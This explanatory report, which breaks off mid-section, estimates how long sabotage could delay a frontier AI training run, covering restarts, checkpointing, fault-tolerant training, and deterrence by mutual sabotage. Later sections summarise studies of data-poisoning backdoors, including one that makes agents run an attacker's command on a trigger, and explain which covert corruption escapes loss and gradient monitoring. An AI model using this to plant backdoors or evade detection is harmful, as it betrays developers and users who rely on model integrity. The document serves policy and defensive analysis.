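# How Long Sabotage Could Delay a Frontier AI Training Run

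## What a training run consists of and how delay is counted

A frontier AI training run is the computation that sets the billions of internal numbers, called parameters, in one of the most capable AI models of its day. A run uses a huge cluster of specialized chips, draws as much electricity as a town, and can last for months. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states could deter a rival from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage its runs. How well this threat works depends on whether losing a run would delay the rival by weeks or years.

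The length of the delay depends on which part of the run an attack damages. Operators can restore a corrupted file from a copy within hours, but a wrecked power supply takes longer to replace.

### Inside a run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the system computes how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, then adjusts them all slightly. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete public record of this process, documenting six open models with their logs and intermediate checkpoints. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Its main training stage took 450,000 steps, each on a batch of some 34 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. The leading American labs publish far less about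 their training runs, which are larger but have the same parts.

No single chip could do this in a useful time, so a run spreads the work over thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. At the frontier the count has passed 100,000. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang gave that figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and said 400,000 more GPUs were coming. A Korean news report, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"* (박, 2026), notes that he did not say what the additional chips would do or when they would start.

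These accelerators work in sync. Each processes its share of the batch, the network combines the results, and the next step begins only when the combined result is ready. The K2 Team's largest run also split the model across accelerators, so the failure of one would lose the slice of the parameters it held. One failure can therefore stop the whole run. *FailBench* (2026) injected the same faults into seven designs for distributed training and found six configurations that halted completely when a single worker crashed. Two looser designs, in which workers do not all wait for one another, degraded gradually.

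Hardware faults are routine at this scale, so operators keep spares. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators in 63 servers, with 60 servers for training and three as spares. Accelerators in the same server exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second. The links between servers are among the fastest on the market but more than ten times slower than that. A separate network carries training data and checkpoints to and from storage. A run depends on all three kinds of connection. Idle accelerators in another building are not automatically a substitute, because they may lack fast enough links to one another.

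A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's full state, from which training can resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its contents as the parameters, the optimizer state (running averages of recent changes, used to determine the next ones), the position in the training schedule and the state of the random-number generators. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 1/1,800 of its largest model's main training stage. It kept a milestone copy roughly every 5,000 steps, deleted most of the others over time, and used a scheduled job to send completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

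If checkpoints are saved, destroying the building need not destroy the work, provided that a copy exists elsewhere and the attacker has not reached that too. The finished parameters of the 375-billion-parameter model occupy 758 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger, but storing it still takes very little equipment compared with the hardware that produced it. Even a partial copy is useful. The K2 Team began the second phase of that model's main training from the parameters alone, discarding the optimizer state and letting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, climb back over 1,000 steps, about 0.2 percent of the total.

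The main stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, and it uses most of the computation in *K2-Horizon*. A shorter stage on more carefully chosen text follows, and then post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcomes, and the system adjusts the parameters to favor what scored well. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions from the same checkpoint, then merged them in a few minutes. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days along its longest path, and all of post-training took 13.3 days.

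Reinforcement learning also changes how a run recovers from an interruption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a set-up in which one group of accelerators generates the attempts and another updates the parameters. The generating group keeps no state of its own, so an operator can restart it and load the latest parameters. Restarting the updating group requires a checkpoint and a network configuration that leaves out the failed server.

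The computing equipment depends on power and cooling. The accelerators that the K2 Team used are rated at 700 watts each, so a hundred thousand of them would draw 70 megawatts, not counting the other processors, the network or the cooling. Newer accelerators draw more. Transformers step the incoming electricity down to usable voltages, and switchgear (heavy breakers and switches) distributes it. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling plant removes. If either the power or the cooling fails, the run stops, even if every accelerator and checkpoint is intact.

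### A stream of runs

AI projects now produce a series of models rather than ending with one large training run. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22, an average of one every 19 days across the two companies (*平均6天一个新旗舰*, 2026). Google released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune (2026).

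Not every release requires a new pretraining run. A lab can put further reinforcement learning on a model it already has. The K2 Team spent two weeks on post-training, which suggests how a lab could release models only weeks apart. Not every run ends in a release, either. The K2 Team published logs for 58 training runs behind its six models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. An attack that stopped only the final runs would therefore have left about 90% of that spending unaffected. This estimate covers one company in one year, and the share may have changed since.

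Schedules also slip without sabotage. Google had expected to release its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, but Fortune reported in early September that it had still not been released. A two-month delay caused by sabotage would be about as long as this one.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they drew a parallel with nuclear deterrence, arguing that states will be motivated to sabotage any rival project that threatens to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before they do. If each side expects sabotage to defeat its own attempt, neither has much reason to try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists escalating methods, from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks and, as a final resort, kinetic attacks, meaning physical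 strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes model poisoning, which corrupts the model itself, and places the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains at the extreme end. MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. Critics such as Wildeford and defenders such as AI Frontiers, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, disagree about whether states would believe the threat. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

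### Downtime and delay

Nominal downtime is the calendar time for which a run or site is stopped, and operators can read it from a log. Effective delay is how much later the project reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack. To calculate it, one must estimate when the project would have reached that capability without the attack, allowing for any other delays it would have had anyway.

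Suppose an attack stops a lab's main run for eight weeks. Meanwhile, its researchers keep experimenting on other machines and find an improvement that takes three weeks off the remaining training. The nominal downtime is eight weeks, but the effective delay is five. Such gains are to be expected in a field where computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI has also estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. By the same logic, a project that has to start again can use better chips and algorithms than it did the first time.

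The total delay can also be longer than the stopped run's log shows, because the lab may have counted on the stalled model to help build the next one. If the model arrives late, its successors may be late as well. That help is no longer negligible. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead on its own at 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, as 新智元 reported.

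### How to count the time

It helps to work out the nominal downtime first and convert it afterwards. The calculation depends on what the attack damages, not on the weapon used. A logical attack corrupts software, data or the state of the run but leaves the equipment intact. A physical attack ruins equipment, so a cyberattack that burned out machinery would count as physical.

For a logical attack the time lost is a plain sum:

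> lost work + detection + diagnosis + restart

The total delay is the sum of four consecutive periods, provided they do not overlap. Lost work is the training done between the last clean checkpoint and the attack. Detection runs from the attack until someone notices it, and training done in that interval is worthless if the corruption has spread through it. Diagnosis is the time engineers need to find the cause and choose a checkpoint they trust. Restart is the time needed to reload that checkpoint and return to full speed.

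If an attack only crashes the run, detection takes minutes and the total delay may be a few hours. Suppose instead that an attack corrupts the run an hour after the last clean checkpoint, the corruption goes unnoticed for ten days, engineers take three days to trace it, and the restart takes four hours. The total delay is then a little over 13 days, most of it spent before the corruption is detected.

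The sum also assumes that a clean checkpoint survives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every 50 to 100 steps and keeping the last three copies. That is ample protection against a crash, but if corruption began 1,000 steps ago, all three copies would postdate it. Milestone copies like the K2 Team's go back much further, but they are spaced further apart, so a rewind may discard more good work. The longest rewind in that team's largest pretraining run was 4,217 steps, just under 1 percent of the total. If no clean copy survives, the entire run could be lost.

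A physical attack calls for a different calculation, since the project has a choice. It can move the run to other machines or repair the site, and the run stays down only for the shorter of the two:

> the shorter of moving and rebuilding, where
> rebuilding = damage assessment + the longest of (chips, power, building) + commissioning

Commissioning means installing and testing the equipment until the site can train again. The lost work and the restart also count toward the delay, but they are a small part of it if a recent copy of the run is stored elsewhere.

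The three tasks in the middle run in parallel, so only the longest of them adds to the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessing the damage takes one month, replacing the accelerators eight, replacing the power equipment 18, repairing the building 12, and commissioning three. The project can order accelerators and transformers in the same week and set builders to work while it waits for both. Rebuilding therefore takes 1 + 18 + 3 = 22 months. Adding up all five tasks would give 42 months, which overstates the delay by 20.

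In this example, destroying the accelerators added no delay, because the replacements would have had to wait for electricity anyway. The same rule limits what the defender can save. If it had stored spare transformers and cut the power task from 18 months to ten, the building would have become the slowest task and the total would have fallen to 16 months, a saving of six months rather than eight. The rule applies only to tasks that can proceed at the same time. When one task has to wait for another, their times still add up.

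The project could also move to another site, in which case the 22-month repair would not affect when the model is finished. Suppose training resumes elsewhere after three months, on half as many accelerators, with four months of training left at the original speed. The run is stopped for three months, which is its nominal downtime. At half speed the remaining work takes eight months instead of four, so the model arrives seven months late.

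## How a run restarts after an interruption

Large training runs stop several times a day because of ordinary faults, and operators now restart them quickly. Their records give a rough minimum for the delay from a successful attack, which is the time lost if the attack stopped the run but left the checkpoints and nearly all the equipment intact.

### The steps of a restart

When an accelerator fails in a conventional run, the operator stops the whole job, replaces the faulty machine and starts every machine again from the last checkpoint. Lao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainMover*, break down the average restart of a production job on 8,192 accelerators at a large cloud provider:

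| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Assign replacement machines | 1.50 |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Rebuild the communication groups | 1.09 |
| Warm up the software | 1.80 |
| Total | 6.47 |

The total covers only the restart itself, not detection, diagnosis or lost work.

Noticing a fault can take longer than repairing it. A failed machine often sends no error message, so the others wait for its data until a time limit expires. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's communication library sets this limit at ten minutes by default because a shorter one would trigger needless restarts whenever a machine was merely slow. Operators can avoid the wait by checking the hardware directly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ByteRobust, that polls every machine at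 intervals of seconds and detects a lost accelerator in ten seconds and a dead network card in 30.

The operator then has to isolate the faulty machine, which is hard when thousands of machines have all stalled together. ByteRobust compares what the software on each machine was doing at the time and flags the machines that differ from the majority. It removes the whole group those machines belong to, perhaps eight machines when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this waste because a longer search would keep nearly 10,000 accelerators idle. Meta built a tool that traces which accelerators the others are waiting for. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool identified the right server for 97.8 percent of about 1,500 faults introduced deliberately in smaller jobs. Each analysis takes less than five seconds.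 Faults that corrupt the numbers without stopping the run are much harder to trace.

The next step is to get replacement accelerators. Meta found that this step alone can take five minutes if the job returns all its accelerators to a shared pool and requests a new set. Reserving a few spares for the job removes most of that delay.

Accelerators exchange data within fixed communication groups, and each accelerator belongs to several, so a conventional restart sets up all the connections again. This takes longer in larger runs. In Meta's tests, the time rose from 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators to about 200 seconds with 98,000.

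The machines then load the checkpoint, compile their code and queue up training data. Meta's first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one restart in which loading the saved state took only 11.8 percent of the time between the failure and the next completed step. An intact checkpoint preserves the work already done, but most of the delay comes from getting thousands of machines to run together again.

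In reinforcement learning, the operator may not have to restart everything. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that identifies which group of machines has failed, restarts only that group, and keeps the attempts the model has already generated.

### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating work after a failure. Engineers balance these costs with a rule that Young proposed and Daly later refined, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts:

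> best interval between checkpoints = √(2 × time to write a checkpoint × mean time between failures)

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives it in a few lines. Call the writing time *c*, the interval *t* and the mean time between failures *M*. Writing checkpoints uses up a fraction *c/t* of the run. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, and this costs a further fraction *t*/2*M*. The total is

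> *c/t* + *t*/2*M*

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at *t* = √(2*cM*), where the run loses a fraction √(2*c/M*) of its time.

Daly's version adds repair and recovery time to *M*, according to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013). The addition matters little when failures are hours apart and recovery takes minutes.

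For Meta's Llama 3 run, Epoch AI put the time to write a checkpoint at 2.5 seconds and the time between failures at about three hours. With those figures, the rule gives an interval of four minutes between checkpoints. An average failure would destroy two minutes of training, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would together take up 2.1 percent of the run. Perfect timing would gain an attacker little, because striking just before each save would destroy four minutes of training instead of two.

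Writing a checkpoint now barely interrupts training. ByteRobust copies the training state into the memory of the same machine and of another one after every step, which pauses the run for only a few hundredths of a second. In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) assume that a Meta cluster saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, detects a fault in one minute and restarts the run in six. A failure loses half a checkpoint interval of training on average, so the expected loss per failure is 125 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds, or about nine minutes. Only about two of those minutes are repeated training, so saving more often would reduce the loss only slightly.

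The simple rule breaks down if failures come faster than checkpoints, because the run may have to attempt the same stretch several times before it can save. Epoch AI's fuller formula gives the expected time to get from one checkpoint to the next as

> *M*(*e*^(*t/M*) − 1) + *c*

With an average of one failure per interval between saves, the work takes 1.7 times as long as it would without failures. With an average of three, it takes 6.4 times as long. Neither figure includes time spent restarting. But if a run saves every few minutes, something would have to stop it every few minutes to slow it this much.

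### The operating record

Operators summarize all these losses as effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent making progress that is not later lost. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators. Unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours, and 78 percent of them were attributed to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Effective training time still exceeded 90 percent.

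ByteDance's ByteRobust did better, reaching up to 97 percent over a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators. Most of its repairs were simple. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine that had failed a routine check resolved 33 percent of failures, and retrying resolved another 23 percent. Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Changes to code or data accounted for 17 percent of the incidents ByteDance logged over three months, and one job on 1,000 accelerators started 28 times in ten days.

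Meta's efficiency did not fall at twice the scale of Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent efficiency for a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total at eight accelerators per server. The most common cause was high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory mounted beside the processor, which accounted for 23 percent of interruptions.

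Other large operators report similar results. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives Google's comparable measure as 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 and 93 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, which spanned multiple data centers. Nvidia put downtime from hardware failures below 1 percent for its 2024 and 2025 runs on fewer than 10,000 accelerators.

But recovering in minutes requires mature automation. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-accelerator cluster whose software retried a failed job about every 11 minutes. Only four of 12 series of retries ended in a successful restart. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. A project with less experience than Meta or ByteDance could take hours to recover from a fault that those companies would recover from in minutes.

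### Training through a failure

Beyond about 32,000 accelerators, restarting every machine after each fault wastes a lot of time, because larger runs fail more often and take longer to restart. At 100,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of ten minutes. That leaves eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

That result depends heavily on the failure rate. Scaling up the rate from Meta's own 32,000-accelerator job would give a failure every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute recovery would then leave 80 percent of the time for training. Lao and colleagues combined a 4.45-minute restart with failure rates from other Meta clusters and projected a loss of 32 percent at 128,000 accelerators. A run with a conventional design at this scale could thus lose anywhere from a fifth to more than half of its time.

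Meta's new design avoids restarting the whole cluster after an interruption. It divides the cluster into replicas, each with thousands of accelerators and a complete copy of the model. Each replica trains on its own share of the data, and the replicas combine their results at the end of each step.

If a machine fails, the other replicas wait 60 seconds, then drop the affected replica and continue training. The failed replica finds a replacement machine and restarts on its own. To rejoin, it copies the current state from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. It has done no training in that step, so it contributes zeros to the combined result. It then applies the same update as every other replica, so all of them hold the same model again.

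Meta tested this on 98,000 accelerators in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas. The team killed one replica, and after a pause the other 11 continued at their normal speed. Salpekar and colleagues count three minutes per failure in which training stops completely, then seven minutes at eleven-twelfths of full capacity. With a failure every 18 minutes, the method raises effective training time from 44 to 80 percent.

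The 80 percent figure is a projection from one short test, and it assumes shorter pauses than the test measured. Training paused for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The team traced 90 seconds of this to a feature that smooths power use and to a software bug. It found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured pauses, the same calculation gives about 72 percent, still far above 44 percent.

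Dropping a replica also leaves some steps with less data, which could in principle harm the model. Meta tested this with much smaller models on 256 accelerators, removing up to three replicas at a time. Training fluctuated briefly, but the final results were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a related method that Google has used in production, in which training continues on the remaining groups of chips when one group fails. An interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for healthy machines. The run then continues at about 97 percent of its normal speed during the repair. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. Rearranging the groups took about half of the remaining time, and rare cases in which the method failed took the other half.

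*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser design, which divides the chips into "learners" that train without waiting for one another. A central program merges whichever updates arrive in time. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, one failed about every 26 seconds. A conventional run spent 27 percent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a run that could shrink and grow like Google's and 88 percent for a run with eight learners. Models trained with learners performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the largest had nine billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

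Operators can also use extra computation to make a run more resilient. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several groups of machines overlapping shares of the data, so a step can finish even if some machines drop out. This takes two to three times the computation, so it is worthwhile only when failures are so frequent that a run would otherwise spend most of its time restarting.

### How operators size their spares

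A run can recover in minutes only if spare machines are ready. The number needed depends on how often machines fail and how long they take to repair or replace. Epoch AI gives the example of a million accelerators in 125,000 machines, with 20 machines failing every hour. If each takes a day to replace, an average of 20 × 24 = 480 machines are out of service at any time, so the run needs about that many spares on average, less than half a percent of the total.

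ByteDance estimates each machine's daily chance of failure, treats failures as independent, and keeps enough spare machines to cover 99 percent of cases. A job on 1,024 machines gets four spares, which have already passed their checks and loaded their software. Lao and colleagues also have each spare run through the start of training in isolation. In their tests on 1,024 accelerators, such a spare could replace a failed machine in less than 30 seconds.

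Other companies keep more in reserve. Alibaba sets aside 6 percent of its accelerators, according to Lao and colleagues, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators in a cluster of 24,000. One reason for large reserves is that a spare without fast links to the rest of the job may be useless. Quirk and colleagues modeled a cluster of about 74,000 accelerators in racks of 72, with repairs taking 24 hours. The most productive arrangement kept eight accelerators in every rack idle as spares, plus 1.4 percent in spare racks. After losses to idle spares and failures, 68.5 percent of the cluster's accelerator time went to productive work.

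This plan would not cover an attack that disabled more machines than there were spares. ByteDance's extreme case, to which it gives a 1 percent probability, is a failed network switch that cuts off 32 machines at once. With four spares, the job would have to wait for 28 more machines.

### What repeated interruptions would cost

Suppose that each successful hit stops a run and costs it 15 minutes. That allows one minute for detection, ten for Meta's conventional restart at 100,000 accelerators, and a few for repeating lost steps. The share of time lost is the cost of a hit divided by the interval between hits:

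> 15 minutes ÷ 30 minutes = one half

To halve the run's speed, the attacker needs a hit every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Extending a 90-day run to 180 days means keeping up that rate the whole time, for a total of 8,640 hits. A one-week delay takes 672 hits. One hit every two and a half hours slows the run by only a tenth.

Fault-tolerant designs further raise the number of failures a saboteur would need to cause. Meta calculates that when one replica is lost, the run stops for three minutes and then operates at slightly reduced capacity for seven, losing the equivalent of about 3.6 minutes of the whole cluster's work. To halve progress, a saboteur would then have to cause a failure about every seven minutes. Meta already expects 80 ordinary failures a day at this scale, so a few more would barely change the schedule.

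### Failures that arrive together

These calculations assume that failures are small and independent, as most published failures are. The cooling system caused only two of the 678 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 32,000-accelerator job. Douillard and colleagues simulated failures at random, and Lao and colleagues provide a single spare because two machines rarely fail at once. An attacker can make many components fail together, or attack the storage and backups that recovery depends on.

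Simultaneous failures sometimes happen by accident. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several power events that made the entire fleet of machines unusable. Spares in the same fleet don't help then, and neither do replicas that have all gone down together.

Copies held in the machines' memory are vulnerable in the same way. Epoch AI calculates that keeping three copies instead of two makes losing all of them about four million times less likely. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a power cut could erase all three at once. Epoch AI leaves fires and power outages out of its model and recommends remote storage to protect against them.

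After a complete outage, Meta's replicated design would have to restart from the copy in remote storage, which it updates every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that copy would be up to 33 minutes old, and the run would lose about 17 minutes of training on average. The restart itself could take much longer. The 504-accelerator cluster had two storage bottlenecks without any attack. During one model's training, the machines competed for access to the data so badly that starting up took over eight hours. The other bottleneck appeared only with 60 servers, after tests on two to four had shown no problem.

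If an attack also destroyed the recent checkpoints, the operator would have to go back to an older one. The K2 Team's milestone copies are spaced about 1.1 percent of the main training stage apart. With the same relative spacing, a 90-day run would have one milestone per day, so losing everything newer than the last milestone would set the run back by at most a day. To destroy weeks of work, an attacker would have to destroy the milestones as well, or corrupt the run without being noticed for weeks.

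## Whether training can be covertly degraded

Covert degradation damages a training run that still appears to be going well. It could slow the training or make the finished model less capable. It could also leave the model's capabilities intact but add a hidden behavior, so that its owner could not rely on it.

Slower training is easier to notice than the other effects of sabotage, including damage to the model itself, because operators measure speed at every step. Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time, so a further 10 percent slowdown would at least triple the loss. Engineers would soon notice, though they might blame failing hardware.

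### Silent corruption in experiments

Much of the evidence about subtle damage comes from faulty chips, which can give wrong results without raising an error. This is called silent data corruption. Google estimated that it affected the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3. Experiments on silent data corruption show which kinds of damage monitoring catches, but they don't show the most damage a saboteur could do, because a saboteur could choose which errors to introduce.

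Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrong answers. The team paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using software that fixes the order of every operation. With the order fixed, healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from corruption.

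The errors were mostly rare and came in bursts. In a test of individual computations, three of the 15 servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9 percent of the values wrong in one type of computation. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large or too small. But the errors had much less effect on the gradient, the full set of changes that a training step calculates for the parameters. The largest gradient error, on the worst server, was 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient.

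Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up while they pretrained a model similar in design to Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. On every faulty server, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy server. But the model's parameters steadily diverged from those of the model trained on the healthy server. One faulty server made no errors for the first 450 steps, after which its model's parameters quickly diverged too.

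Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, even though some servers made errors millions of times more often than others. The team concluded that an error only puts training on a different path, and that ordinary training then moves the two models further apart. Different parameters do not necessarily make a model worse, since two healthy runs also end up with different parameters if they read the same data in a different order.

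To see whether the faults reduced model quality, the team fine-tuned an existing seven-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained on most of the faulty servers scored about as well as the one trained on a healthy server. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than a second healthy model's did when it was trained on the same data in a different order. But on one set of questions, the loss jumped during training on three servers. Two of those models recovered, but the third's loss jumped near the end of training, and it scored zero, compared with 90.8 percent for the healthy model. Anyone watching the loss would have seen the jump and could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint.

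These were short runs on single servers. A frontier run averages each server's gradient with those of many others, which dilutes an error from one server but also spreads it to every copy of the model.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced errors so that they could control where and when each one occurred. Their main tests used a model with 60 million parameters and corrupted about one step in ten, far more often than errors occur in real training. Every corrupted run ended with different parameters from the same run without errors, but most finished with nearly the same loss. Others failed conspicuously because numbers became so extreme that the arithmetic broke down. On models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious prevented most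 of the harm.

Errors that are hard to detect can do more lasting damage than obvious ones. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted 1 percent of the steps in part of the training of two models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters. The errors that raised the loss most sharply tended to fade as clean steps followed. The most lasting damage came from errors in one part of the computation, which barely changed the loss at first. These errors could escape monitoring of both the loss and the size of the model's internal signals, but they left the loss higher at the end of training.

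None of the three teams produced a model that was much less capable while its loss looked normal. When corruption did not affect the loss, Ma and colleagues found that the resulting models were different but about as good.

### Behaviors implanted through training data

An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The usual goal is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

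Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents this takes. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise, which is harmless and easy to measure. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning impractical for very large models.

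Degrading a frontier model's general abilities would take far more than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor. A backdoor adds a single association with a cue that rarely appears elsewhere, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts it. General abilities such as grammar or arithmetic rest on patterns that recur across billions of tokens, and a few hundred documents cannot outweigh them. The backdoor also stays hidden because it changes the model's behavior only when the trigger appears. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions without the trigger, the poisoned model scores the same as a clean one.

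A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though they found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data for three models with a backdoor meant to make them run a command chosen by the attacker. They then trained each model to operate a computer, using only clean data and including a reinforcement-learning stage.

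The behavior survived. On 92.7 percent of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers, the largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the other trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of their responses. Larger models were more susceptible. A model with 600 million parameters ran the command on 13.1 percent of prompts with the more effective trigger. A single run with far less poison, 2,500 documents, and the weaker trigger produced the behavior on only 1.4 percent of prompts.

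*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite about model size. In its experiment, planted discussions made models favor one of two named entities. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. A general preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger. None of these studies tested models near frontier scale. The K2 Team's largest model has more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest that Hu and colleagues tested.

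### What the owner can see

Developers often train a series of smaller models first and use them to predict how the loss should fall in the large run. A loss above the predicted curve suggests a problem only if the gap is larger than normal variation. Altenbernd and colleagues trained their smallest model ten times without errors, from different random starting points, and the final loss varied by about 0.14 percent on either side of the average.

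Suppose that doubling a run's computation lowers its loss by 3 percent. Damage that raised the loss by 0.14 percent would then waste about 3 percent of the computation, or three days of a 90-day run. If developers could predict the loss only to within 1 percent, an attacker could waste about a fifth of the computation, or 18 days, without the loss looking wrong. An accurate prediction therefore limits how much general damage an attacker can hide. It does not protect against backdoors, and it can mislead if the same corruption affected the smaller models used to make it.

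A sudden jump in the size of the gradient can expose a bad step before it does much harm. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient normally measured about 2, and some errors in the stage of training that calculates gradients raised it to between 100 and 10^19. Errors in the earlier stage, when the model makes its predictions, changed the parameters without such a jump. Poisoned documents can also pass unnoticed, because the hardware processes them correctly.

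Regularly testing saved checkpoints on standard tasks would catch a broad loss of ability, including a collapse like the one Ma and colleagues saw. It is a poor way to find a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. The four-billion-parameter models Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean version.

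**Repeated computation.** If two machines run the same program on the same data in the same order, their results should match exactly. Ma and colleagues first tried building checksums into the arithmetic, which needs less computation, but found that this did not detect errors reliably. They suggest adding one extra group of machines that repeats a different group's work at each step and compares the gradients. Google did something similar with spare machines when it trained Gemini.

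The cost and speed of this check depend on how the run is divided. With 100 groups, one extra group adds about 1 percent to the computing bill and checks each group once every 100 steps. If a single group corrupts one step in 100, the check will catch it after about 10,000 steps on average, or a little over two days at 20 seconds a step.

Xia and colleagues instead repeat only the most vulnerable computations and monitor the rest, which lengthened training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent in their tests. That would add about 1.5 to 6 days to a 90-day run. A rival could therefore cause a small delay without attacking, if the owner was worried enough to run such checks throughout. But repeating computations can't expose poisoned data or an altered program, because both machines will compute the same wrong answer.

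Developers can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every approved data file and program. If someone later changes a file, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. This catches tampering that repeating the computation misses, provided the intruder cannot also change the recorded hashes. It does not catch files that were already bad when the developer approved them.

Filtering the data before approval is difficult because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter removed 90 percent, 250 would remain, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their simpler backdoor.

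### The cost in days

A slowdown costs its size multiplied by its duration:

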